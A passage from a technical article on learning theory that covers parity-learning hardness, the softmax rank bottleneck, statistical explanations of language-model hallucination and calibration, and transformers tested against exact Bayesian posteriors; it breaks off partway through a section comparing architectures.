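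*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that one query can have a noticeable coefficient on only about 1/τ² possible sets. In the 30-bit task with τ = 0.05, roughly the precision of an average over 400 examples, a query can distinguish at most 256 of the 4,060 sets from random labels. For the other sets, the query may return the same answer as it would for random labels. Any such algorithm therefore needs at least 16 queries. For ten hidden bits among 100, the same calculation gives 68 billion queries. Barak and colleagues state that, in general, the number of queries times 1/τ² must be at least of order n^k for k hidden bits among n.

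The bound allows for worst-case errors in the answers, whereas the errors in real gradients come from rounding and sampling. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that stochastic gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries if its gradients are imprecise enough relative to the batch size. If they are precise enough, it can imitate any algorithm that reads individual examples, but Barak and colleagues note that solving parities this way takes a very particular network.

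The bound also concerns the worst case: for every algorithm, some hidden set is hard to learn. No set is hard for all algorithms, because an algorithm that always returns a given set's parity learns that parity at once. Shoshani and Shamir therefore fixed the algorithm, using gradient descent with added Gaussian noise and a loss that rewards correlation with the label. They proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian starting weights makes almost no progress on any single large parity unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of bits in the hidden set. The constants are loose, so if the weights start at a typical size of 1, the theorem covers only sets of more than a thousand bits.

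### The long plateau and the sudden drop

Ordinary training can find three hidden bits among 30. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on noiseless parities, with n = 10, 20 or 30 input bits, k = 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits, and fresh examples at every step. For every combination of network, batch size, distribution of starting weights and loss (including cross-entropy), at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. On these small problems, the number of steps grew like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The exponent was larger on bigger problems.

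In most runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that this was not a random search suddenly succeeding. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of their million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took about the same time even when trained on different examples. Very wide networks, which would search many places at once, were not proportionally faster.

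This happens because the gradient pushes the right weights slightly harder than the others from the beginning. Suppose each input bit is +1 or −1, and a ReLU unit weights all 30 bits equally and is on when at least 18 of them are +1, which is 18% of the time. The slope for the weight on bit i is proportional to the average of the label times bit i over the inputs that turn the unit on. Without noise, this product is the parity of the other two hidden bits if bit i is hidden, and a parity of four bits if it isn't. Whether the unit is on has a correlation of 0.0083 with a two-bit parity but only about −0.0007 with a four-bit one. With the noisy labels, the average push is 0.0067 on the three right weights and about 0.0005 on the other 27.

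The random error from a single example is about 0.43, so a step on a small batch is almost all noise. But the push on the three weights adds up in proportion to the number of examples, while the noise grows only with its square root. The two are equal after about 4,000 examples, and the three weights stand out reliably after some tens of thousands. Until then the loss hardly changes, because partial knowledge of the set does not improve predictions. Barak and colleagues plotted the weights during this flat phase and saw them grow gradually. They also proved, for an idealised network, that when k is at least 3 and n is large, the error rate stays above 49% for nearly all of training.

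Some runs were repeated with noisy labels, on 50 input bits with three hidden bits. Networks with 100 ReLUs found the hidden bits even when 49% of the labels were flipped, although they did not always reach perfect accuracy. The plotted runs used the hinge loss, which is not minimised by the true posterior, so they are evidence that training can find the hidden bits but not that the outputs settle at 0.1 and 0.9.

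Later work has narrowed the gap between what training needs and the lower bound. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer network can learn the parity from about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, if each step uses only the signs of the gradient. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that greater width can make up for less precise gradients. In a network with on the order of n^(k−1) parameters, one round of coarse gradients is enough to identify the hidden set, while a single unit's gradients can identify it only if they are precise enough to detect a very small difference, like the one between 0.0067 and 0.0005 above.

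More data may not help if computation is the bottleneck. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers for 10,000 steps on parities of half the input bits. Beyond a certain point, a larger training set gave lower accuracy than a smaller one whose examples the model saw more often. Training accuracy on the large sets was also low, so the cause was slow optimisation, not overfitting. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the number of steps grew with the data.

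### Local minima, plateaus and lower bounds

You can't tell from a flat training curve why training has stalled. At a local minimum, as with the ReLU that was off for every input, training longer doesn't help. On a plateau, some direction lowers the loss, but the slope is so small that visible progress takes many steps, as in the runs of Barak and colleagues. Local minima and plateaus are features of particular places in weight space, whereas a statistical-query lower bound means that every algorithm of a certain class needs many steps on some target, whatever network it trains.

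Learning can be hard in the worst case even when bad local minima are not the obstacle. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplying them step by step up a tree. Small networks of this kind can represent every parity, so the statistical-query bound applies to them. Yet the researchers proved that the loss has no bad local minima among settings whose weights are as small as possible for the function the network computes. From any other setting short of the optimum, some path leads to a lower loss without ever going up.

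They suggest that very flat saddle points cause the difficulty. At one of these points, the network gives both labels a value of 0.5 on every input. For the parity of all n bits, they proved that moving a small distance r away from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so a move of length 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. The proof uses squared error and noiseless targets, and it doesn't establish that gradient descent passes close to this point.

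### What makes parities easier to learn

Much of the difficulty comes from having to find all the hidden bits at once. Suppose the true posterior also depended a little on the first hidden bit alone, and a little on the parity of the first two. Gradient descent could then find the first bit from its correlation with the label, use it to find the second, and use both to find the third. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function as the largest number of new bits that must be found together. The leap is 1 in this example and 3 for the three-bit parity alone.

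Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function of n bits with leap L takes about n^(L−1) steps to learn, or about n steps if L is 1. With 30 bits, that is 30 steps for the staircase and 900 for the pure parity, ignoring constant factors. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure. In their simulation with 100 input bits and a target whose terms involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, the error fell in separate drops with a plateau before each. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites proofs that gradient descent needs the conjectured number of steps for parities, under assumptions such as noisy gradients. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to hierarchical staircase functions, a larger class.

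Learning is also easier when the input bits are not equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time, the other two hidden bits contain an odd number of ones 37.5% of the time. The noisy label is then positive for 60% of inputs where a given hidden bit is 1, and for 40% of inputs where it is 0. Each hidden bit therefore predicts the label on its own, and a few hundred examples are enough to detect this. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel proved in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) that after a random shift in the bit probabilities, a two-layer ReLU network can learn any function of a few bits from about n² examples, however many of those bits must be found together.

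*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by extending the result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to any family of almost pairwise independent targets and any regular network and loss, except when the input distribution is carefully tuned. It adds that examples from a favourable distribution can often be computed from less favourable ones, as in recent attacks on a cryptographic problem called learning with errors.

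A model that is shown the intermediate steps also doesn't have to find all the bits in the hidden set at once. Kim and Suzuki (2024) trained a one-layer transformer to write out the parity of a growing part of the hidden set before giving the answer. When the training data included the correct intermediate parities, the model learned the task in one gradient update. Their paper, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, also proves that any gradient method of finite precision needs many iterations without those parities. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly derives a better learning bound for the parity of all the input bits when the intermediate steps are shown.

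### What cryptographic assumptions add

Without label noise, parity is easy for an algorithm that looks at individual examples. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The equation has one unknown per input bit, which is 1 if the bit belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. With 30 input bits, a little over 30 examples usually determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination finds them immediately, even though there are about a billion possible hidden sets. The statistical-query bound still holds here because it covers only algorithms that work with averages.

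Noise spoils this method because one wrong equation can change the whole solution. With 30 bits, the chance that all 30 labels are correct is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so solving a few dozen random batches and checking each answer on further examples will usually still find the set. With 1,000 bits, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a better method, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, but its running time still grows faster than any power of n. For small hidden sets, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm runs in time n^c with c growing more slowly than k.

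Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm of any kind solves this problem for large n. This assumption, called learning parity with noise, covers more algorithms than the statistical-query bound, but nobody has proved it. According to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), cryptography and learning theory have relied on it since the early 1990s. For learning with errors, a related problem, proofs show that an efficient algorithm for random instances would also solve certain lattice problems in the worst case. Learning parity with noise has only partial results of this kind, so the main evidence for it is that decades of attempts have not produced a fast algorithm.

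The assumption matters for probabilities because anyone who could estimate them accurately could also find the hidden set. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) uses this argument to show that a learner with a small KL divergence from the true probabilities would solve learning parity with noise. In the 30-bit task, suppose a classifier's excess loss is 0.016 nats. Its mean squared error is then at most 0.008, so its output can be off by 0.4 or more on at most 5% of inputs. On the rest, its output is on the correct side of one half, which gives the noise-free parity. Flipping one input bit then changes the predicted label at least 90% of the time if the bit belongs to the hidden set, and at most 10% of the time if it doesn't. A few dozen random inputs per bit are enough to distinguish the two cases.

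If the assumption is true, no efficient training method, whether or not it uses gradients, can bring the cross-entropy close to its lowest possible value on large problems of this kind, even with as many labels as it can process in the time allowed.

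## Next-word prediction in language models

A language model is a classifier whose input is some text, called the context, and whose labels are the entries of a fixed vocabulary. These entries are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, but we call them all "words" below. Pretraining, the first stage of training, minimises the model's cross-entropy on a huge collection of documents, with each word serving as the label for the text before it. Researchers often report the exponential of the cross-entropy, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a loss of 3.91 nats, the same loss as a uniform guess among 50 words.

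In the parity task, nearly all the excess loss was optimisation error. In a language model, all three errors occur together. The clearest restriction on the model family comes from the last layer.

### The rank limit

The network turns the context into a hidden vector of d numbers. Each word in the vocabulary has its own d output weights, and its logit is the dot product of these weights and the hidden vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The output weights are the same for every context, so the context can influence the probabilities only through the d numbers in the hidden vector.

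*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows that the length d of the hidden vector limits which probabilities a model can produce. A table of logits with one row per context and one column per word has rank at most d. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. Each log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every word in the row, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however powerful the network that computes the hidden vector.

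The smallest example has d = 1 and three words with output weights −1, 0 and 1. If the hidden number is h, the probability of the middle word is

1 / (e^(−h) + 1 + e^h)

The sum of e^(−h) and e^h is at least 2, so this probability never exceeds one third. Suppose the true probabilities in some context are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The model's best fit is h = 0, which gives each word a probability of one third and an excess loss of 0.46 nats. As with the sigmoid fitted to the staircase, more data would not reduce this excess loss.

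Similar conflicts can occur with more dimensions. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose output weights tend to form a parallelogram. The logits of "king" and "woman" then have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", so the product of the first two probabilities equals the product of the other two. If "king" and "woman" both had a probability above one quarter, "queen" and "man" would together need more than one half, and the total would exceed 1. The model therefore cannot represent a context where the next word is "king" or "woman", each with probability one half.

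### Averaging several softmaxes

Yang and colleagues replaced the single softmax with a mixture. Their network computes several hidden vectors from the same context, applies the softmax to each, and averages the probabilities with weights that also depend on the context. One softmax can then favour "king" and another "woman". The logarithm of an average is not a weighted sum of the logits, so the rank limit no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table of log-probabilities had a measured rank of 400 with one softmax and 9,981 with the mixture.

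The mixture lowered the loss on test text with roughly the same number of parameters:

| Text | Perplexity with one softmax | Perplexity with a mixture | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 54.4 | 0.05 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 0.07 |
| 1B Word | 42.8 | 37.1 | 0.14 |

On the largest data set, 1B Word, the mixture lowered the training loss by about as much as the test loss, so it fitted the data better rather than just overfitting less. Yang and colleagues found no gain when the model predicted single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the rank limit to restrict the model.

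Rank does not explain the whole gain, however, because most of the improvement came after most of the increase in rank. With three softmaxes, the rank on Penn Treebank was 6,467, but the perplexity was 58.6, almost the same as the ordinary model's 58.8 at the same stage of training. With 15 softmaxes, the rank rose to 9,981 and the perplexity fell to 56.0. The mixture also made training two to three times slower.

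### Words that can never rank first

The middle word in the three-word example can tie for the highest probability but never have the highest alone. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the general version. Each word's output weights are a point in d-dimensional space. If a word's point lies inside the region enclosed by the other words' points, then for any hidden vector, some other word lies further in that vector's direction and has a higher logit. The inner word's probability is therefore always below one half. Averaging several softmaxes does not remove this limit, because an average of numbers below one half is also below one half.

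Demeter and colleagues searched for inner words in small models trained on WikiText-2. Their approximate method found 6,155 in a model with 50 hidden dimensions and 2,064 in one with 200. For each word, they took the highest probability that the larger model gave it anywhere in the training text. The top 500 of these probabilities averaged 0.1% for inner words and 99% for other words.

These errors barely affect the average loss. Demeter and colleagues added a trigram model, which predicts from counts of three-word sequences, to a mixture model with 100 dimensions. They blended in its predictions wherever an inner word was likely to follow. Perplexity on inner words in the test text fell from 646 to 307, which lowers the loss by 0.74 nats per word. Perplexity over the whole text fell from 67.4 to 67.0, or 0.006 nats per word.

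Tests of models in use have found few words that can never be ranked first. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an exact test of whether any hidden vector puts a given word first. It found no such unreachable words in seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Thirteen of 143 translation models had them, all from one collection with 512 dimensions. The affected tokens were mostly odd single characters and rare fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found none in two more transformer models.

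The problem disappears in many dimensions because nearly every point is then the farthest out in some direction. With random output weights for 10,000 words, Grivas and colleagues expected every word to be able to rank first once the dimension d exceeded about 30. But being able to rank first is a much weaker property than having the right probability in every context.

### Does the limit matter at current sizes?

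*CSV-Decode* (2025) reports that recent models typically have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives wider ranges, up to 300,000 tokens and 16,384 numbers. A typical vocabulary is about 30 times as large as the hidden vector, so the rank limit still rules out most conceivable tables of probabilities.

The limit rules out much less if only the likely words matter. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two hidden dimensions are enough to give the most likely word its correct probability in every context, whatever the vocabulary size. This works if the words' output weights are spaced evenly around a circle. The word that the hidden vector points at ranks first, and its probability rises from one over the vocabulary size to nearly 1 as the vector grows from zero. The remaining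 probability goes to the word's neighbours on the circle, whether or not they are plausible. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result to the top m words. Even random output weights can give accurate probabilities for fairly large m.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 contexts from the text used to train Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted which words followed each context in that text. He then fitted the best possible table of logits with rank 2,560, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, without requiring any network to compute it. This table came far closer to the counts than any Pythia model did, so the rank limit was not the main source of the models'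 errors on these contexts. Izzo notes, however, that a table covering far more contexts might be harder to fit.

### A narrow layer also slows training

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer causes optimisation error even where it causes no approximation error. Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, one per word in the vocabulary. To adjust the rest of the network, it must compress these slopes into d numbers, one for each entry of the hidden vector. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this step removed 95–99% of the length of the slope vector.

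To measure the effect of the output layer's rank, they trained eight models with the same 4,096-dimensional network but output layers of rank 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. Because a lower rank also shrinks the model family, this experiment cannot separate the two kinds of error.

In their second experiment, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol, so the first symbol determines the rest. A model with 576 hidden dimensions can represent this language for any vocabulary size. Training succeeded with 16,384 symbols, but with 131,072 the model failed at every learning rate they tried and often produced the wrong symbol. However, the training set stayed the same size, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and about 300 times with the largest.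 Some of the failure may be due to having fewer examples of each symbol.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, used a mixture similar to Yang and colleagues'. They averaged the softmax with a second distribution over words copied from earlier in the context. Copying is often useful because about 60% of the tokens in their training text had already appeared in the same context. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with copying reached the final loss of models without it 1.25 to 2 times faster. Their perplexity was also 0.5 to 1.5 points lower on documents unlike the training text. Predictions improved even for words that the model did not copy, which supports the view that the extra path helps to train the whole network.

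### From writing text to judging it

Finite data cause a different kind of error. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, explains them as ordinary classification errors. It converts any language model into a classifier that labels statements valid or invalid.

Start with a set of plausible statements, V of them valid and E of them errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors. The test set for the yes-or-no question is half statements from the training distribution, which the argument assumes are all valid, and half errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Then

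error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and their probability under the training distribution.

Twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid examples that it rejects.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E under the model, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability the model gives them.
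- The share of valid examples rejected is the training distribution's probability for all rejected statements, which is within δ of the model's probability for them. Part of that probability belongs to rejected errors. The rest belongs to rejected valid statements, which have at most 1/E each and so at most V/E together.

Adding the two shares gives at most the model's whole error rate plus V/E plus δ.

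For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, and the classifier can do little better than chance. The bound then puts the error rate on such statements close to 1. This is consistent with a model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates, which produces a wrong one 364 times out of 365.

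### Facts that occur once

A method found by Alan Turing can estimate, from the training sample alone, how much of the text a language model must produce concerns facts it has never seen. If N questions come independently from the same source, the chance that a given one has no duplicate among the other N − 1 equals the chance that another question from that source would be missing from a sample of N − 1. The fraction s of training examples whose question occurs exactly once therefore estimates the probability that the next question is new.

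Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern. For each question, one answer is correct, chosen at random from a set, and the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". For any training method, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern people mentioned once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size is large unless there are very many examples. With a million training examples and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7%, and with ten thousand the bound is empty. With a billion, it is 18.9%. A matching method exists whose error rate is at most about s, roughly what results from answering every question seen in training correctly and guessing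 uniformly on the rest.

Such a model is calibrated, because the dates it gives a probability of 1/365 are right one time in 365. But the true posterior puts nearly all its probability on the correct date, so the model's excess loss on that date is about 5.9 nats. Like the constant predictor from the first section, the model has only grouping loss, here caused by missing data.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in simulations with n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences. As the share of facts that occurred once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%, matching the slope of one half in the version of the bound it tested. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. As the theory predicts, this made the model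 less calibrated and increased its KL divergence.

### Other sources of falsehoods

The general bound applies whatever makes valid statements hard to recognise, so every cause of error in the earlier sections has a counterpart in language models. For example, the model family may be unable to represent the distinction between valid and invalid statements. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it must give "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", and likewise for "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model errs at least half the time.

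Counting letters may be a modern case. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten separate trials. The model receives the word as four tokens instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counted correctly.

Computational hardness also causes errors. For example, no efficient method can tell the correct decryption of a coded message from a wrong one, for reasons similar to those that make noisy parities hard to learn. A calibrated model must therefore make errors on such questions unless "I don't know" is a common answer to them in the training text. Falsehoods in the training text cause further errors, as do questions unlike anything in it.

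### What the bound assumes about calibration

The bound implies errors only when δ is small. A model that only repeats random statements from its training text makes no errors, since the argument assumes that the text is true. The bound allows this because the model's δ is large. The model gives all its probability to statements it has seen, while the training distribution gives about s of its probability to statements the model hasn't seen. The model's population loss is also infinite, because it gives new valid statements a probability of zero.

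Kalai and colleagues expect cross-entropy training to keep δ small because of their rescaling argument from the section on misspecified logistic regression. As the model starts to rescale the probabilities of all accepted statements, the slope of the loss has magnitude δ. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

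The argument applies to the population loss, not to the training loss. For the model that repeats its training text, the slope measured on that text is zero, even though δ is large. Checking δ therefore requires text the model was not trained on. The difference between the two losses matters less for models that see most of their training text only once or a few times, since they have less opportunity to memorise it.

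Replies to the argument have mostly questioned its other assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala (2024) counts a statement as true if the source of the documents could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would then count as hallucinating whenever it stated a fact absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. *Innovation* also looks for a condition weaker than calibration that still leads to hallucination. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the 2024 bound with a calibration error anywhere from 0 to 1, so the bound can be vacuous for a badly calibrated model.

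### How well calibrated are pretrained models?

Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. This agrees with the results of Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues on short answers. But a multiple-choice question has only a few labels, and a model that is calibrated on those can still give poor probabilities to ordinary next words.

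Tests on ordinary text also have limits. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a calibration test for 45 public models. The test adjusts the probability of the most likely word by fitting a slope and an offset on its logit, then measures how much the loss falls on held-out text, where a large fall means poor calibration. The adjustment leaves the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged, so the test cannot detect errors in them.

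Izzo compared each Pythia model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary with the frequencies observed in the training text. He used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 to 1. He sampled equally from common and rare contexts and from short and long ones, because nearly all contexts in ordinary training text are so long that they occur only once.

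For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056. These were mostly contexts with one possible continuation, such as fixed passages of computer code. The contexts in the tenth of the sample with the largest distances occurred a median of two times in the whole training text. A frequency based on one or two examples is a poor estimate of the true posterior, and the model's broader distribution is probably nearer to it. Fitting the training text exactly in those cases would have added estimation error.

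The surprising errors were in contexts that occur at least 10,000 times and can continue in many ways. In these contexts, the model was further from the observed frequencies when the next word was more uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model). One example, which occurs 14,151 times, is a line of Java code that ends just before a variable name chosen by the programmer. The model's distance from the observed frequencies there was 0.79, and its predictions had an entropy of 6.91 nats, compared with 5.74 for the frequencies. In all four examples of this kind that Izzo lists, the model was underconfident, spreading its probability too widely. He chose the worst cases, so they don't show how common such errors are.

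Chance explains only part of these differences. Izzo compared models trained with different starting weights and data orders. Two runs of the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, differed more from each other than from the frequencies. For larger models the reverse was true, so most of their error was systematic. The results for the 12-billion-parameter model are less certain, because its developers set its starting weights incorrectly.

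### After fine-tuning

The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, because later training does not only minimize cross-entropy. A system that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would have a large δ because its answers would not follow the distribution of the training text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

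Missing knowledge of rare facts doesn't explain every hallucination in fine-tuned models. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions gave substantial probability to the correct answer in 16–47% of their hallucinations, and that this share rose with model size. The paper attributes this to instruction training, which concentrates the probabilities on fewer words.

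Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. A model would then need accurate probabilities to score well.

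## Networks tested against a known posterior, 1991 and 2025

Izzo's counts from training text estimate the true posterior poorly in rare contexts. Researchers who generate their own data can use Bayes' rule to calculate the true probability of each label at every input, then compare a trained network's outputs with those probabilities.

### One input and two labels

Richard and Lippmann ran this test in 1991 on problems with a single numerical input. In one of them, two labels were equally common, and each label's inputs came from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 2. The means were −4 and 2 for the first label and −2 and 4 for the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first label at x is its density there divided by the sum of the two densities. It is close to 1 far to the left, falls to 0.20 near x = −1.2, rises to 0.80 near x = 1.2, and then falls towards 0. Logistic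 regression on x cannot fit this curve, because its predicted probability can only rise or only fall as x increases.

Richard and Lippmann trained a network with one hidden layer of 24 units on 4,000 examples per label, using each example once. Its outputs followed the true posterior curve closely, and so did those of a similar network on a problem with three Gaussian classes. They published the results as curves, without a table of errors, so we can't express the match in nats.

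Most of the runs minimised squared error, which is also lowest at the true posterior. Repeating the test with two forms of cross-entropy gave about the same accuracy. The softmax form did slightly better where the plotted label was improbable.

The fit was worst where inputs were rare. The plots run from −16 to 16, but only about nine of the 8,000 training inputs would lie more than 8 units from zero, so errors beyond that distance hardly affect the loss. Richard and Lippmann also tried radial basis function networks and polynomial networks, and both did worse in these regions. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a chosen centre, output almost zero there whatever the true probability was, and polynomial networks behaved erratically.

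In the 1991 experiments, accuracy fell with smaller training sets (3,000 and then 1,000 examples per label) and smaller hidden layers (12 and then 4 units). It was also fairly sensitive to the step size, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.5. The 1991 paper listed limited data, the wrong network size and imperfect search procedures as possible causes of poor estimates. These correspond roughly to estimation, approximation and optimisation error, which Bottou and Bousquet separated formally 16 years later.

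The experiments don't separate the three errors, however. If the smaller training sets were also used only once, a quarter of the data meant a quarter of the training steps, so optimisation error could have grown along with estimation error. A four-unit network may be harder to train as well as less able to represent the curve.

Richard and Lippmann suggested two checks for when the true posterior is unknown. The outputs for the different labels should add up to 1 at every input, and the average output for each label should equal that label's frequency. Their network had a separate output for each label and nothing forced the outputs to add up to 1, but the sum stayed close to 1 everywhere. Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the outputs match the posterior. A constant model that outputs the label frequencies passes both, and a softmax always passes the first because its outputs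 add up to 1 by construction.

### Tasks with exact answers

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested modern networks on harder problems that Bayes' rule still solves exactly. The network had to base its predictions on the evidence given with each problem. Every training batch used new problems, so memorising old ones did not help.

In the bijection task, a random rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner from the same 20. The network sees some of the pairs, then a new symbol, and predicts its partner. Partners that have already appeared are impossible, and the others are equally likely. After 15 pairs, five partners remain, each with probability 0.2, and the lowest possible expected loss is log 5 = 1.61 nats. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules, far more than any training run could cover.

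The second task uses hidden Markov models, random processes that move among hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols. For each sequence, they drew new probabilities for the moves and symbols and gave them to the network at the start. The forward algorithm computes the exact posterior over the current state. At each step, it updates the state probabilities for a possible move, then multiplies each by that state's probability of emitting the symbol just seen and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if only two states are possible, each with probability 0.5, and they emit the observed symbol with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25.

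Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact answers, with an average divergence of 0.0008 nats on the bijection task and 0.0001 nats on the hidden Markov task. The divergence was larger, 0.034 nats, on a third task, linear regression with three unknown weights and six data points.

The two smallest figures are probably too low. Agarwal and colleagues also report average total variation distances of 0.027 for the bijections and 0.018 for the hidden Markov models. Grouping the labels into those the model overrates and those it underrates reduces any prediction to two labels, so by the inequality from the first section, the divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance. If the averages for distance and divergence cover the same predictions, the divergences must be at least 0.0015 and 0.0006 nats. They also give the divergence as KL(model‖Bayes),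 the reverse of the one that cross-entropy measures. On the bijection task it would be infinite, because a softmax always leaves some probability on impossible partners, so the calculation must have clipped or excluded these.

These problems do not change the conclusion that the transformers were accurate. Agarwal and colleagues report a divergence below 0.01 nats at every position of the bijection task, where the entropy averages about 2.2 nats.

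### Sequences longer than those in training

Agarwal and colleagues trained the networks for the hidden Markov task on sequences of 20 steps, then tested them on longer ones. They compared the entropy of each prediction with the entropy of the exact posterior, and the table gives the average absolute difference in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). The third column is for a network trained without attention in its top two layers. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier positions.

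| Steps in the sequence | Full transformer | No attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The full transformer's error grew almost 400-fold from 20 steps to 50, but it remained small and did not jump at step 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the network applies the same update at every step. The other network was also accurate on sequences of the training length, but its error at 50 steps was most of 2.32 bits, the entropy of five equally likely states. So two networks can both nearly match the posterior on the kinds of input they trained on and still differ greatly on other kinds.

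Entropy is also an incomplete measure, because a network's predictions can have the right entropy but give high probability to the wrong labels. The divergences reported for the hidden Markov task cover only sequences of the training length.

### A limit of the family or of training?

Agarwal and colleagues ran the same tasks on three other architectures. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Mamba also keeps a fixed-size memory, but its update depends more flexibly on the input. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers without memory or attention. Agarwal and colleagues also added a recall task, in which the network receives 16 cue-target pairs and must then output the target for a given cue.

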